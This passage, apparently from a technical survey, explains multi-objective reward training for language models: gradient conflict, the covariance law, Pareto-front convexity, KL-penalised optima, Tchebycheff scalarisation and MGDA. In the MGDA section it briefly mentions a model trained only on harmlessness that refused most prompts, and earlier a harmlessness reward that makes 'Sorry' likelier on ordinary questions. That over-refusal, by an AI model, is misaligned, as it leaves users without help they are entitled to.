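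⟨g_1, g_2⟩ ≈ (1/B²) Σ_a Σ_b A_1(a) A_2(b) ⟨ψ_a, ψ_b⟩.

Both sums run over every token in the batch. The terms with a = b are the single-token products above. The other terms pair the first objective's advantage on one token with the second objective's advantage on a different token, possibly in a response to a different prompt. A batch of 64 responses with 500 tokens each has 32,000 single-token terms and about a billion cross-token terms. Each single-token term is large, but in a big enough batch the cross-token terms largely determine the result.

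A small batch can exaggerate the conflict between the true gradients if the two rewards usually disagree about individual responses. Estimating both gradients from the same responses adds terms to the double sum that compare each response with itself. In a batch of B responses, these are 1/B of the terms, so they matter much more in a batch of 4 than in one of 400.

### How shared parameters link tokens and prompts

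The factor ⟨ψ_a, ψ_b⟩ measures how much making token b more likely also makes token a more likely. For a whole network it has no simple formula, but for the last layer Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ResRL*, split it into two parts. That layer multiplies a vector x, the network's internal summary of the text so far, by a matrix to produce a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Let π be the vector of predicted probabilities, and let e_a be a vector with 1 for the token actually written and 0 elsewhere. The last-layer part of the inner product is

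⟨e_a − π_a, e_b − π_b⟩ · ⟨x_a, x_b⟩.

The first factor compares the tokens and the predictions for them, and the second compares the contexts.

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) works out a simple case in which M next tokens are equally likely after the same text. The inner product of the tokens' log-probability gradients is (M − 1)/M · ‖x‖² for a token with itself and −‖x‖²/M for two different tokens, because one token can gain probability only if others lose it. A conflict therefore doesn't require opposite advantages. If the kindness reward gives "Quite" a positive advantage and the candour reward gives "Not" a positive advantage, the product of the advantages is positive but the inner product is negative, so the pair contributes a negative term to the inner product of the two rewards' gradients.

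Yuan and colleagues also measured these links in GPT-2 small, an early language model. They trained it on pairs of sentences that labelled a message's sentiment and differed in one word, "positive" or "negative". The cosine between the gradients for those two words was negative. It was much higher for the words the sentences shared, sometimes close to 1. Longer shared endings also raised the cosine between the gradients of the whole responses.

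Such links can produce conflict over wording that neither reward is meant to judge. Suppose one response has a positive advantage for helpfulness, another has a negative advantage for harmlessness, and both begin with the same phrase. Part of the helpfulness gradient then raises the phrase's probability, while part of the harmlessness gradient lowers it. *DaGRPO* (2025) describes the same mechanism with a single reward. When a right answer and a wrong answer share tokens, GRPO raises the probability of those tokens in the right answer and lowers it in the wrong one. These effects nearly cancel if the two advantages, each divided by the length of its response, are similar in size.

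The links also extend across prompts. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) compared the context vectors x for distinct prompts and responses. Their average cosine was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, and the lowest values were positive. The paper also proves that if the inner products between context vectors are never negative, the last-layer part of an update that rewards a token raises that token more than any other in every context. The rest of the network can counteract this by learning to tell contexts apart.

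Tomihari studied one reward at a time, but the result suggests how two rewards could conflict without scoring the same response. Suppose a harmlessness reward applies only to dangerous requests and favours answers that open with "Sorry". Training on it changes the last layer in a way that also makes "Sorry" more likely in reply to ordinary questions, where a helpfulness reward penalises it. Scoring helpfulness and harmlessness on separate prompts, as in Anthropic's original data, therefore doesn't rule out a gradient conflict.

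### The local covariance law

Lu and Jiang approach the question through the rewards. They consider a combined score s(x, y), such as a weighted sum of rewards, and ask what one step of training on s does to each objective. Their idealised step changes the probabilities directly. For each prompt, it chooses the distribution q that maximises

E_q[s] − (1/η) · KL(q ‖ π_θ).

This is the KL-penalised problem behind DPO, with the current policy as the reference and 1/η in place of β, so it has the same kind of solution: π_θ(y|x) · exp(ηs(x, y)), divided by a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For small η, exp(ηs) is about 1 + ηs and the constant is about 1 + η s̄, where s̄ is the average score for the prompt. The new probability of a response is therefore about

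π_θ(y|x) · (1 + η(s(x, y) − s̄)).

Responses with above-average scores become more likely in proportion to their lead. Multiplying by r_i, summing over responses and averaging over prompts gives the local covariance law:

change in J_i = η · E_x[Cov(r_i, s)] + terms of order η².

The covariance is positive if responses that score well on s also tend to score well on r_i. To first order, an objective therefore rises if its reward covaries positively with the combined score and falls if it covaries negatively. The proof requires bounded rewards and a finite average of exp(ηs). Lu and Jiang also show that a positive first-order gain survives PPO-style clipping if the clipping removes little enough of the gradient.

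For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into

Cov(r_i, s) = w_i Var(r_i) + Σ_(j≠i) w_j Cov(r_i, r_j).

The first term, the objective's own weighted variance, is never negative, so the objective falls only when negative covariances with other rewards outweigh it. In the three-response example with equal probabilities, the first reward has a variance of 0.167 and a covariance of −0.033 with the second. Training on the weighted sum lowers J_1 only if the second reward's weight exceeds 5/6. A reward that the policy seldom earns has a small variance, so a weaker negative covariance can outweigh it. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise has a variance of 0.25 when half the answers are right, but only about 0.02 when 2% are. Lu and Jiang suggest that interference can arise this way, with easy objectives dominating the combined score and leaving a harder one with a small or negative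 covariance.

They illustrate the law with a policy that has only two responses. One is good for a given objective and the other is bad for it, but the combined score favours the bad one. At each step, the log-odds of the bad response rise by η(s_bad − s_good), so its probability p approaches 1. The covariance is

Cov(r_i, s) = p(1 − p)(r_good − r_bad)(s_good − s_bad),

which stays negative as long as the policy gives both responses.

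Suppose a model gives either a long, correct answer or a short, wrong one, each half the time. Accuracy has a weight of 0.4 and brevity 0.6, so the correct answer scores 0.4 and the wrong one 0.6. With η = 1, the law predicts that the first step will lower accuracy by 0.05, and the exact figure is 0.0498. After ten steps, accuracy has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. The combined score rises throughout, and each response is Pareto optimal, so training has improved the weighted objective as specified. The result is a failure only if the weights misrepresent what the developer wanted. If the model could also give a short, correct answer, a better policy would exist, though training would still have to find it.

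In training runs, the law explained some declines but not others. Lu and Jiang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on IFEval, a set of prompts with checkable instructions, giving equal weights to constraint following, brevity and a "helpfulness" reward that counted words up to 150. Helpfulness covaried negatively with the combined score on about 42% of training prompts and ended 0.04 below its starting value, while constraint following gained 0.19. In a run on the mathematics problems of MATH-500, accuracy fell from a peak of 0.50 to 0.36 although almost no prompts had a negative covariance. The gradient cosines in their mathematics runs were also mostly non-negative, so a test for gradient conflict would not have predicted the decline either.

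Lu and Jiang attribute the mismatch to the fact that the law describes only one small step. If accuracy's covariance was positive throughout, small idealised steps would have kept raising accuracy on the training prompts, so the fall must have come from something the law omits, such as sampling noise, large steps, or differences between training and test prompts. The covariance still works as a warning sign and takes little compute, and Lu and Jiang's method COVER uses it to decide when to give an objective more weight.

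### When the two tests disagree

The covariance of two rewards and the inner product of their gradients can have opposite signs. Another policy, with three responses and one logit for each, is an example. The last two rows show how each kind of step for the first reward changes the probabilities, per unit of η.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
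| First reward | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Second reward | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| First advantage | 1 | −4 | 1 |
| Second advantage | −1 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| Change from the covariance law's step | +0.6 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| Change from a gradient step on the logits | +0.216 | −0.208 | −0.008 |

The products of the advantages are −1, 2 and 3.5. The covariance weights each product by the response's probability, which gives −0.6 + 0.4 + 0.7 = +0.5. Each logit gradient contains the probability once, so the inner product of the two gradients weights each product by the probability squared, which gives −0.36 + 0.08 + 0.14 = −0.14. Training on the first reward therefore helps the second objective if judged by the covariance, but hurts it if judged by the inner product.

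Both results are correct, but they describe different steps. Responses 1 and 3 are equally good on the first reward, so the covariance law's step raises their probabilities by the same proportion. The second objective rises because response 3 scores 4.5 on it. The gradient step instead raises the logit of response 1 three times as much as that of response 3, because response 1 is already three times as common. Response 3 then loses a little probability despite its high reward, and the second objective falls.

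Whether two gradients conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, depends on the parameterisation, which is how the parameters determine the probabilities. Changing the units of a single parameter can change the sign of the inner product. For example, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −2) have an inner product of −1. If the first parameter is measured in units twice as large, they become (2, 1) and (2, −2), with an inner product of +2. The units do not affect whether a common ascent direction exists, because any step that raises both objectives can be rewritten in the new units.

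Lu and Jiang show that, for a policy with one logit per response, the covariance describes a natural-gradient step. The natural gradient measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities, so the step's first-order effect does not depend on the parameterisation. Language models usually train with neither of the two steps in the example, because they have far fewer parameters than possible responses and optimisers such as AdamW rescale each parameter's update separately. Fang and colleagues therefore limit their first-order guarantee to the combined gradient before the optimiser changes it. A cosine between raw gradients also describes a somewhat different step from the one that training takes.

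### Conflict in preference data

In DPO, a reward conflict appears as a pair of responses with opposite labels. Suppose one objective prefers response a and the other prefers b. Let h be the gap between their DPO rewards, β log(π_θ(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) − β log(π_θ(b|x)/π_ref(b|x)), and let v = ∇log π_θ(a|x) − ∇log π_θ(b|x). The pair's contributions to the two objective gradients are

β(1 − σ(h)) · v and −βσ(h) · v.

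The pair's two gradient contributions always point in exactly opposite directions, but they have equal lengths only when h = 0, as at the start of training. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one loss as the negative of the other, which is true only of the gradients' directions. A weighted sum of the losses settles on a compromise for this pair. With a weight w on the first objective, the contributions balance when σ(h) = w. A weight of 0.8 gives h ≈ 1.39, the same gap that DPO would learn from labellers who preferred response *a* 80% of the time.

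Opposite labels are common in the usual datasets. Chen and colleagues prepared 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, each with a human judgement of quality and an automatic preference for the shorter summary. Annotators preferred the longer summary in 60% of the pairs, so the two labels were opposite in those cases. In their work on Pareto optimality, Li and colleagues found opposite labels for helpfulness and harmlessness in 53.83% of pairs from BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions. In HelpSteer, which rates general qualities such as correctness and verbosity, at least two objectives disagreed on 11.86% of pairs when three were considered, and on 17.94% when five were considered.

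Two unrelated sets of labels would disagree on half the pairs, so 60% and 54% indicate objectives that are only mildly opposed. With three unrelated sets, at least two would disagree on 75% of pairs, so HelpSteer's objectives mostly agree. These rates are also weak evidence about the gradients. If the directions v for all pairs had the same length and were at right angles to each other, the cosine between two objectives' gradients at the start of DPO would be the share of agreeing pairs minus the share of disagreeing ones, or −0.20 for the Reddit summaries and −0.08 for BeaverTails. Real pairs share wording and parameters, which could move the cosine either way.

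Li and colleagues tested whether opposite labels do harm by training on equally large subsets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of pairs had opposite labels. Scores on both objectives fell as the share rose. At 90%, one method, DPO soups, ended up close to the untrained starting model. DPO soups trains a separate model for each objective and then averages their parameters, so it never combines two objectives' gradients in one update. For this method, the harm came from the opposing labels and the averaging, so changing how an update combines gradients could not have prevented it.

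## Which trade-offs a weighted sum of rewards can reach

Researchers who propose alternatives to a weighted sum most often argue from the shape of the Pareto front. With two objectives, all policies with the same value of w_1 J_1 + w_2 J_2 lie on a straight line in the plane of scores. Maximising the weighted sum slides this line outwards until it touches the last reachable point. The argument then has four steps:

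1. The set of reachable scores may be non-convex, meaning that a straight line between two reachable points can leave the set. The front then has a dent.
2. The sliding line can stop only on the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains every reachable point. Whatever its slope, it comes to rest on the rim of a dent and never touches the inside.
3. Policies inside the dent can still be Pareto optimal, and they are often the balanced ones.
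4. A weighted sum therefore misses good trade-offs, whichever weights the developer chooses.

Suppose a model must always give the same response to a prompt, chosen from three with helpfulness and harmlessness rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). None dominates another. With weights of w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, they score w, 1 − w and 0.4. The larger of the first two scores is always at least 0.5, so the third response never scores highest, whatever the weights.

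Lu, Wang and colleagues use this argument to motivate changing the weights during training, writing that a fixed weighting "provably fails to capture non-convex Pareto fronts". In *MGDA-DECOUPLED*, Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026) write that a fixed weighting leaves "balanced solutions in non-convex regions inaccessible". *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the limitation well known and cites Lu, Wang and colleagues for it. The geometry is correct, so the argument depends on whether the scores a language model can reach form a non-convex set.

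### Mixing policies fills the dents

The example has a dent only because the model must always give the same response. A language model samples its responses, so it can give each of the first two half the time. Its expected rewards are then (0.5, 0.5), which is better on both objectives than the third response's (0.4, 0.4). The third response is therefore no longer Pareto optimal, and maximizing a weighted sum should not select it.

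The set of reachable expected rewards is convex because an expected reward is linear in the response probabilities. Take any two policies π_a and π_b, and suppose π_a writes each whole response with probability λ and π_b writes it otherwise. The expected rewards of this mixture are λJ(π_a) + (1 − λ)J(π_b), where J(π) is the vector of expected rewards for policy π. Varying λ from 0 to 1 reaches every point on the straight line between J(π_a) and J(π_b).

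A single model can do this without a coin toss. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, constructs a policy that averages the two policies' probabilities for the next action, weighting each policy in proportion to the coin's probability of choosing it times the probability that it would have made the earlier choices. If only π_a could have written the text so far, the combined policy continues exactly as π_a would. The combined policy must be able to depend on the whole history, which a language model's state contains.

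*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that the reachable values of stochastic policies form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape with finitely many corners. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and a fixed number of steps, conditions that a language model meets when it has a fixed vocabulary and a length limit. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) describes the same geometry for processes evaluated by long-run average cost. In that setting, every corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, and policies at neighbouring corners differ in only one state.

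At any Pareto optimal point of a convex set, some line (or hyperplane, with more than two objectives) touches the set without cutting through it, and its slope gives weights for which that point maximises the weighted sum. Grand-Clément proves that, for a polytope, every Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum with all weights positive. Conversely, any policy that maximises such a sum is Pareto optimal.

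Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved that the reachable set is convex for tasks with discounted rewards and no fixed end, even when policies depend only on the current state. They attribute distrust of weighted sums to a belief, held for more than a decade, that reachable sets have irregular shapes. The belief is correct for deterministic policies, and Qiu and colleagues confirm that a weighted sum can miss Pareto optimal choices in that case.

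Some developers run models deterministically, always taking the most probable token. Such a model can't flip a coin between responses, but it can get much of the same effect by varying its responses across prompts, because J_i is also an average over prompts. Suppose two equally common prompts each have the three responses above. A deterministic model can give the helpful response to one prompt and the harmless response to the other, and again reach (0.5, 0.5). With many prompts, the gaps between reachable averages become small.

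Lu, Wang and colleagues add that the mapping from a policy's parameters to its objectives is highly non-convex. That is true, but it doesn't imply a dent in the trade-off curve. If a model gives the first response with probability σ(θ) and the second otherwise, its expected rewards are σ(θ) and 1 − σ(θ). Both are S-shaped functions of θ, but plotting one against the other gives a straight line. A non-convex mapping can prevent gradient ascent from finding the best policy for a given weighting, which is a different problem from that policy making the wrong trade-off.

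The polytope result also assumes that every objective shares the same transition probabilities. This holds when several rewards score the same response, but it can fail if a developer judges an agent's helpfulness in one environment and its safety in another. Grand-Clément shows that the reachable set is then still convex for policies that use the history, but that maximising a weighted sum becomes NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

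### The optimum under a KL penalty

Training normally includes a KL penalty. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) and Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, give each objective its own:

F_i(π) = J_i(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

F_i is no longer linear in the response probabilities, but it is concave, because a mixture of two policies is closer to the reference model than the two are on average. Suppose the reference model gives each of two responses half the time. A policy that always gives one of them has a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, but an equal mixture of the two such policies is the reference model itself, with a divergence of 0. A mixture therefore scores at least as well on every F_i as the average of the two policies' scores. The line between two reachable points lies on or below the front, so the front still has no dents, and some choice of weights reaches each point on it.

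Zhong, Ma and colleagues prove this conclusion for a model that can represent every distribution over responses. Their proof takes the mixture's score to be exactly the average of the two scores, which is true of the rewards but not of the penalty. The conclusion still holds because the mixture's true score is at least that average. They apply the same step to DPO, where it also fails, because DPO's objective depends on logarithms of probabilities. A different argument works for DPO, which maximises the average of log σ(h), a concave function of the gap h between two responses' DPO rewards. If every response has its own logit, h is a difference of logits multiplied by β, plus a constant, so the objective is concave in the logits. This second argument is the relevant one for Vári-Kakas and colleagues, who train with DPO.

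The best policy for a given weighting has the same form as the exact solution behind DPO, with the weighted reward w·r = w_1 r_1 + … + w_m r_m in place of r. Since the weights sum to 1, the m penalties combine into one, and training maximises E[w·r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). For each prompt, define

π_w(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(w·r(x, y)/β) / Z_w(x),

where Z_w(x) is the normalising constant. As in the derivation of DPO, w·r = β log(π_w/π_ref) + β log Z_w. Substituting this into the objective for one prompt gives

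E_π[w·r − β log(π/π_ref)] = β log Z_w(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_w).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if π equals π_w, so π_w is the unique optimum.

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a consequence of this formula. If π_i is the best policy for reward i alone, then π_w is proportional to π_1^(w_1) · … · π_m^(w_m), a geometric average of the separate policies. This differs considerably from picking one of the policies at random for each response. Suppose one policy gives a response with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.0001. Picking between them with equal chance gives the response with probability 0.25, while the geometric average with equal weights is about 0.007 before normalisation. Responses that one objective strongly rejects become rare, and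 responses that are acceptable to all of them become more likely.

The formula also applies when nobody has chosen the weights. Zhong, Ma and colleagues show that when labellers weigh the objectives differently, training on all their rewards together gives π_w with the labellers' average weights, which may not match any individual labeller's weights.

### Ties on flat parts of the front

Without a penalty, the front in the three-response example is the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). With equal weights, every policy on this line has a weighted sum of 0.5, so (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) are equally optimal, and which one training reaches is arbitrary. With any other weights, the only optimum is one of the two ends.

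Lu, Herman and Yu give two reasons why weighted sums work poorly in practice. First, a weighted sum yields the policies inside a flat face of the front only when the weight vector is exactly perpendicular to that face, and a tiny error in the weights yields a corner instead. Second, most reinforcement learning algorithms favour deterministic policies, but almost every point on the front requires a stochastic one.

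A KL penalty breaks these ties because it makes the optimum unique. The table shows the effect for a reference model that gives the three responses equally often, with β = 0.1.

| Weight on helpfulness | Expected rewards without a penalty | Response probabilities with the penalty | Expected rewards with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | any point on the front | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 | (0.48, 0.48) |
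| 0.55 | (1, 0) | 0.63, 0.23, 0.14 | (0.68, 0.29) |
| 0.60 | (1, 0) | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | (0.83, 0.15) |

Lu, Herman and Yu prove a general version for rewards with an added strongly concave term, such as entropy, which measures how random the policy's choices are. Each set of weights then has one best point, which moves continuously as the weights change, and together these points cover the whole front of the modified problem. On four simulated robotics tasks, their algorithm scored higher than two earlier weighted-sum methods and varied less between runs. But the added term distorts the original objectives, and on the one task where they varied its strength, the largest value lowered the final score.

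A weak KL penalty brings back the sudden jumps. With β = 0.01 in the example, changing the weight from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the probability of the helpful response from 0.50 to 0.88. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) explains that as the penalty shrinks, the policy concentrates on the responses that are best for the chosen weights, and so performs worse if someone later evaluates it under different weights.

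### Tchebycheff scalarisation

The best-known non-linear alternative is Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

max_i w_i (z_i − J_i(π)).

Here z_i is an ideal value for objective i, usually the best any policy could achieve if it optimized only that objective. Only the objective with the largest weighted gap from its ideal value affects the result.

On the flat front from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a policy that gives the helpful response with probability p has shortfalls of 1 − p and p. The larger weighted shortfall is smallest when w_1(1 − p) = w_2 p, which gives p = w_1 because the weights sum to 1. A weight of 0.7 on helpfulness therefore selects (0.7, 0.3), and every other point on the line can be selected with its own weights. Minimizing the largest weighted shortfall can also select points in dents in the front. If the model must give one fixed response,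 then with equal weights the largest weighted shortfall is 0.3 for the balanced response and 0.5 for each of the other two, so the balanced response is selected.

Qiu and colleagues prove that this method can reach every Pareto optimal policy with positive weights, whether policies are stochastic or deterministic. It can also return policies that are only *weakly* Pareto optimal, where no other policy is better on every objective, although one might be better on some and equal on the rest. In their example, one option has rewards of 0.8 and 0.7 and another has 0.8 and 0.2. The second is weakly Pareto optimal even though the first dominates it. A smooth version, which replaces the maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, excludes such policies if all the weights are positive.

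The extra control makes training harder. Unlike a weighted sum of average rewards, the largest of several average shortfalls cannot be written as the average of a per-response score. Luo and Pappas point out that non-linear scalarisation breaks the additivity that dynamic programming depends on. Qiu and colleagues avoid this problem by rewriting the task as a game in which the policy improves a weighted sum while a second set of weights shifts towards the objective with the largest weighted shortfall. The method also needs an ideal value for each objective. Zhong, Ma and colleagues found the method less suitable for reinforcement learning than for DPO, because the maximum of a learned reward is hard to determine, whereas the DPO objective can never exceed zero.

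*Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines Tchebycheff scalarisation with a policy and a learned critic. For objectives that are not concave in the parameters, the method guarantees only an approximately Pareto stationary point, from which no small step raises every objective appreciably. The number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/ε² for a tolerance of ε and also depends on the smallest weight.

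If the reachable set is convex, Tchebycheff scalarisation makes it easier to choose a point on the front but reaches no points that weighted sums cannot. Luo and Pappas prove that any scalarisation that improves whenever one objective improves selects a Pareto optimal policy, and that with m objectives, a mixture of at most m deterministic policies can achieve this optimum. The selected policy is also one of the optima of some weighted sum.

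### Balance on average and balance in every answer

The convexity argument concerns averages. A model that gives a harmful answer half the time and refuses the other half has balanced expected rewards, but a user may want every answer to be balanced. Let u be a utility function that turns a list of rewards into one number. Two criteria are then possible:

- The utility of the expected reward, u(E[r]), averages the rewards over responses before applying u.
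- The expected utility of each response, E[u(r)], applies u to each response before averaging. Peng, Tian and Fain (2023), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Nonlinear Preferences*, call this the expected scalarised return.

The two are equal if u is a weighted sum. They can rank policies in opposite orders if u is, for example, the smaller of the two rewards:

| Policy | Expected rewards | Utility of the expected reward | Expected utility |
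|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful or harmless response, half the time each | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Balanced response every time | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Under expected utility, the original complaint is right: the balanced response is the best choice, and no weighted sum selects it. But a developer can fix this without separate gradients for each objective. Expected utility is the average of a single score per response, so the developer can compute u(r(x, y)) and train on it with PPO or GRPO like any other reward. The optimum under a KL penalty has the same form as before, with u(r) in place of w·r. This is more complicated when rewards accumulate over many steps, because the value of the next reward depends on those already earned. Peng and colleagues handle this by tracking the time and the reward accumulated so far.

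The criteria are easy to confuse. Zhong, Ma and colleagues define Tchebycheff scalarisation on the expected objectives and prove their theorem for that version, but their training objective for reinforcement learning applies the maximum to each response and then averages. With equal weights and ideal values of 1, the half-and-half policy has a shortfall of 0.25 under the definition and 0.5 under the training objective. The balanced response has a shortfall of 0.3 under both, so the half-and-half policy is better under the definition and the balanced response is better under the training objective.

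The result also depends on the scale of the rewards, since equal weights would select the balanced response if it scored (0.6, 0.6). Reward models learn their scale from labellers' choices between two definite responses. Labellers don't choose between a certain moderate answer and a coin toss between two extreme ones, so an average reward of 0.5 is weak evidence that people would accept the mixture. Grand-Clément raises a similar concern about medicine, where it may be hard to explain to practitioners that a patient's treatment was chosen partly at random.

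### Limits of a trained network

The proofs of convexity assume that the model can represent every mixture of responses. Zhong, Ma and colleagues consider this assumption easy to satisfy because language models are so expressive. But a network with shared parameters may be unable to change one response's probability without changing others.

An extreme case shows how a dent can return. Suppose a network has a single parameter θ and gives the three responses logits of θ, −θ and 3. At θ = 0, it gives the balanced response about 91% of the time, and its expected rewards are (0.41, 0.41). Raising θ moves them towards (1, 0), and lowering θ moves them towards (0, 1). No value of θ reaches (0.5, 0.5), because the two expected rewards are equal only at θ = 0. The policy at θ = 0 is therefore Pareto optimal among those the network can represent, but it has the lowest equally weighted sum, and no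 other weights select it. Adding a second parameter to control the third logit would remove the dent.

A real model has billions of parameters, so a restriction this severe is unlikely for any one prompt. A small adapter or a short training run may still leave some mixtures out of reach. Zhong, Ma and colleagues report convex fronts in experiments with up to ten objectives, in line with their theory. However, they trained most of those models on weighted sums, which favour the convex parts of a front even if other parts are not convex, so the results support the theory less than they seem to.

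Slow training can also be mistaken for a dent. Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested several methods on a two-parameter problem where one point is best for both objectives. An equally weighted sum took 1,201 steps to reach that point, while their own method took 265. If training had stopped after 300 steps, the weighted sum would have seemed unable to reach it.

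## Update directions that improve every objective

Even when a weighted sum of rewards has the right optimum, a step that raises the sum may lower one of the rewards. Some methods therefore keep the rewards separate. At each step, they compute the gradient of every objective and look for a common ascent direction, one that improves them all. The best known is the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA). The literature describes it as minimising losses, hence "descent", but it works the same way for maximising rewards.

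MGDA comes from engineering design. A 2009 report from the French research institute INRIA, *Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA)*, proposed it as a cooperative phase in which all the design criteria improve. A competitive phase could follow, in which some criteria may worsen so that others can improve. Désidéri (2012), in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, proved that it converges to a Pareto stationary point. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, used it to train deep networks on 2 to 40 image tasks at once.

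### The shortest vector in the convex hull

MGDA mixes the gradients with weights α_1, …, α_m that are non-negative and add up to 1. The set of all such mixtures is the convex hull of the gradients. For two gradients drawn as arrows from the same point, it is the straight line between their tips, and for three it is usually a triangle. MGDA updates the parameters along the shortest vector in this set:

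d = α_1 g_1 + … + α_m g_m, with the weights that minimise ‖d‖².

The shortest vector is useful because of what it implies about the gains. Moving a little way from d towards any gradient g_i stays inside the hull, so it can't lead to a shorter vector. This is possible only if

⟨g_i, d⟩ ≥ ‖d‖².

The left side is the first-order gain of objective i per unit of step size. Every objective therefore gains at least ‖d‖², and objectives with a positive weight gain exactly that much. Fiorini, Duvigneau and Désidéri (2014), in *Optimization of an Unsteady System Governed by PDEs*, prove the equality geometrically by writing the gradient of each positively weighted objective as d plus a vector perpendicular to d, which adds nothing to the gain.

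If d is zero, the weighted gradients cancel, so for any step v the gains ⟨g_i, v⟩ have a weighted average of zero. The gains therefore can't all be positive, which means the parameters are Pareto stationary. So MGDA either finds a step that raises every objective or shows that no step does so to first order.

The same direction also solves the dual problem, which is to find the step v of length 1 that makes the smallest gain as large as possible. The smallest gain can't exceed the weighted average of the gains, which is ⟨d, v⟩ and is at most ‖d‖. The step d/‖d‖ reaches that limit. A variant of this problem penalizes the step's length instead of fixing it. Fliege, Vaz and Vicente (2018), in *Complexity of gradient descent for multiobjective optimization*, credit that variant to a paper that Fliege and Svaiter published in 2000, twelve years before Désidéri's.

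Solving the dual directly would mean searching over as many numbers as the model has parameters. The first version searches over only m weights and needs only the inner products between the gradients. For two objectives, Sener and Koltun give a formula:

α_1 = clip(⟨g_2 − g_1, g_2⟩ / ‖g_1 − g_2‖², 0, 1), and α_2 = 1 − α_1,

with "clip" as in PPO. With more objectives, they start from equal weights and find the objective that gains least from the current mixture. They then shift weight towards it, using the two-gradient formula to decide how far, and repeat.

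### A pair of conflicting gradients

The gradients g_1 = (3, 0) and g_2 = (−1, 1) conflict because their inner product is −3 (cosine −0.71). Their sum is (2, 1), which has inner products 6 with g_1 and −1 with g_2, so a small step along it raises J_1 and lowers J_2.

For MGDA, ⟨g_2 − g_1, g_2⟩ = 5 and ‖g_1 − g_2‖² = 17. The weights are 5/17 and 12/17, and the update is

d = (5/17)(3, 0) + (12/17)(−1, 1) = (3/17, 12/17).

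Both objectives gain 9/17, or about 0.53, which is also ‖d‖².

MGDA's update differs from the plain sum even when the gradients agree. If g_2 is (1, 1) instead, the formula gives a negative α_1, which clipping sets to zero, so the update is just the shorter gradient, g_2. This raises J_1 by 3 and J_2 by 2, but the plain sum would also have raised both objectives.

MGDA has an advantage when several objectives resemble each other. Vári-Kakas and colleagues describe a cluster of four agreeing gradients, for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence, opposed by a single gradient for harmlessness. Suppose the four are all (1, 0) and the fifth is (−0.6, 0.8). Updating along the average gradient, (0.68, 0.16), lowers the fifth objective. MGDA's update is (0.2, 0.4), which raises all five by 0.2. Copies of a gradient don't change the convex hull, so measuring one quality with four similar rewards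 doesn't quadruple its influence.

### Why a small gradient can stall the rest

The convex hull contains every gradient, so its shortest vector is never longer than the shortest gradient. When two objectives conflict, they gain equally from the update, so a short gradient limits both. Suppose J_2 is nearly at its maximum and its gradient has shrunk to a tenth of its former length, (−0.1, 0.1). MGDA now gives this gradient a weight of 0.97. The update is about (0.003, 0.097), and each objective gains 0.009, about 1/57 of its earlier gain.

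A larger learning rate, or an optimiser such as Adam that rescales updates, could lengthen the step again, but the direction is also poor for J_1 because it is almost at right angles to g_1. A step of length 1 in this direction raises J_1 by 0.097, whereas the same length of step along g_1 would raise it by 3.

At the maximum of J_2, g_2 is zero and MGDA stops, whatever the length of g_1. This follows from the rule that every objective must improve, since no small step can improve J_2. But a small step along g_1 would raise J_1 in proportion to the step size η and lower J_2 only in proportion to η². The rule can therefore block a gain in one objective to prevent a negligible loss in another. The Mistral model trained only on harmlessness, which refused most prompts, was probably close to such a point, so MGDA could have done little to make it more helpful.

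MGDA doesn't let a developer choose a trade-off. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* that MGDA stays at any Pareto optimal point it reaches. Where it ends up therefore depends largely on where it started. Their own method keeps the update near the average gradient.

The result also depends on the units of the rewards, a limitation noted in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If a developer multiplies the harmlessness reward by ten, MGDA still equalises the two gains for a conflicting pair, but ten points of harmlessness are now worth one on the old scale, so harmlessness improves a tenth as much as before relative to helpfulness. The scale of a reward model reflects how consistently labellers chose between responses, which has little to do with how much the quality matters. Engineers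 had the same problem, and Désidéri's overview, *Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA) for Pareto-Front Identification*, reports that scaling proved important in experiments and describes variants that normalise the gradients.

### GAPO: rescaling the gradients

Li and colleagues designed gradient-adaptive policy optimisation (GAPO) to correct this bias towards small gradients. It first divides each gradient by a power of its length,

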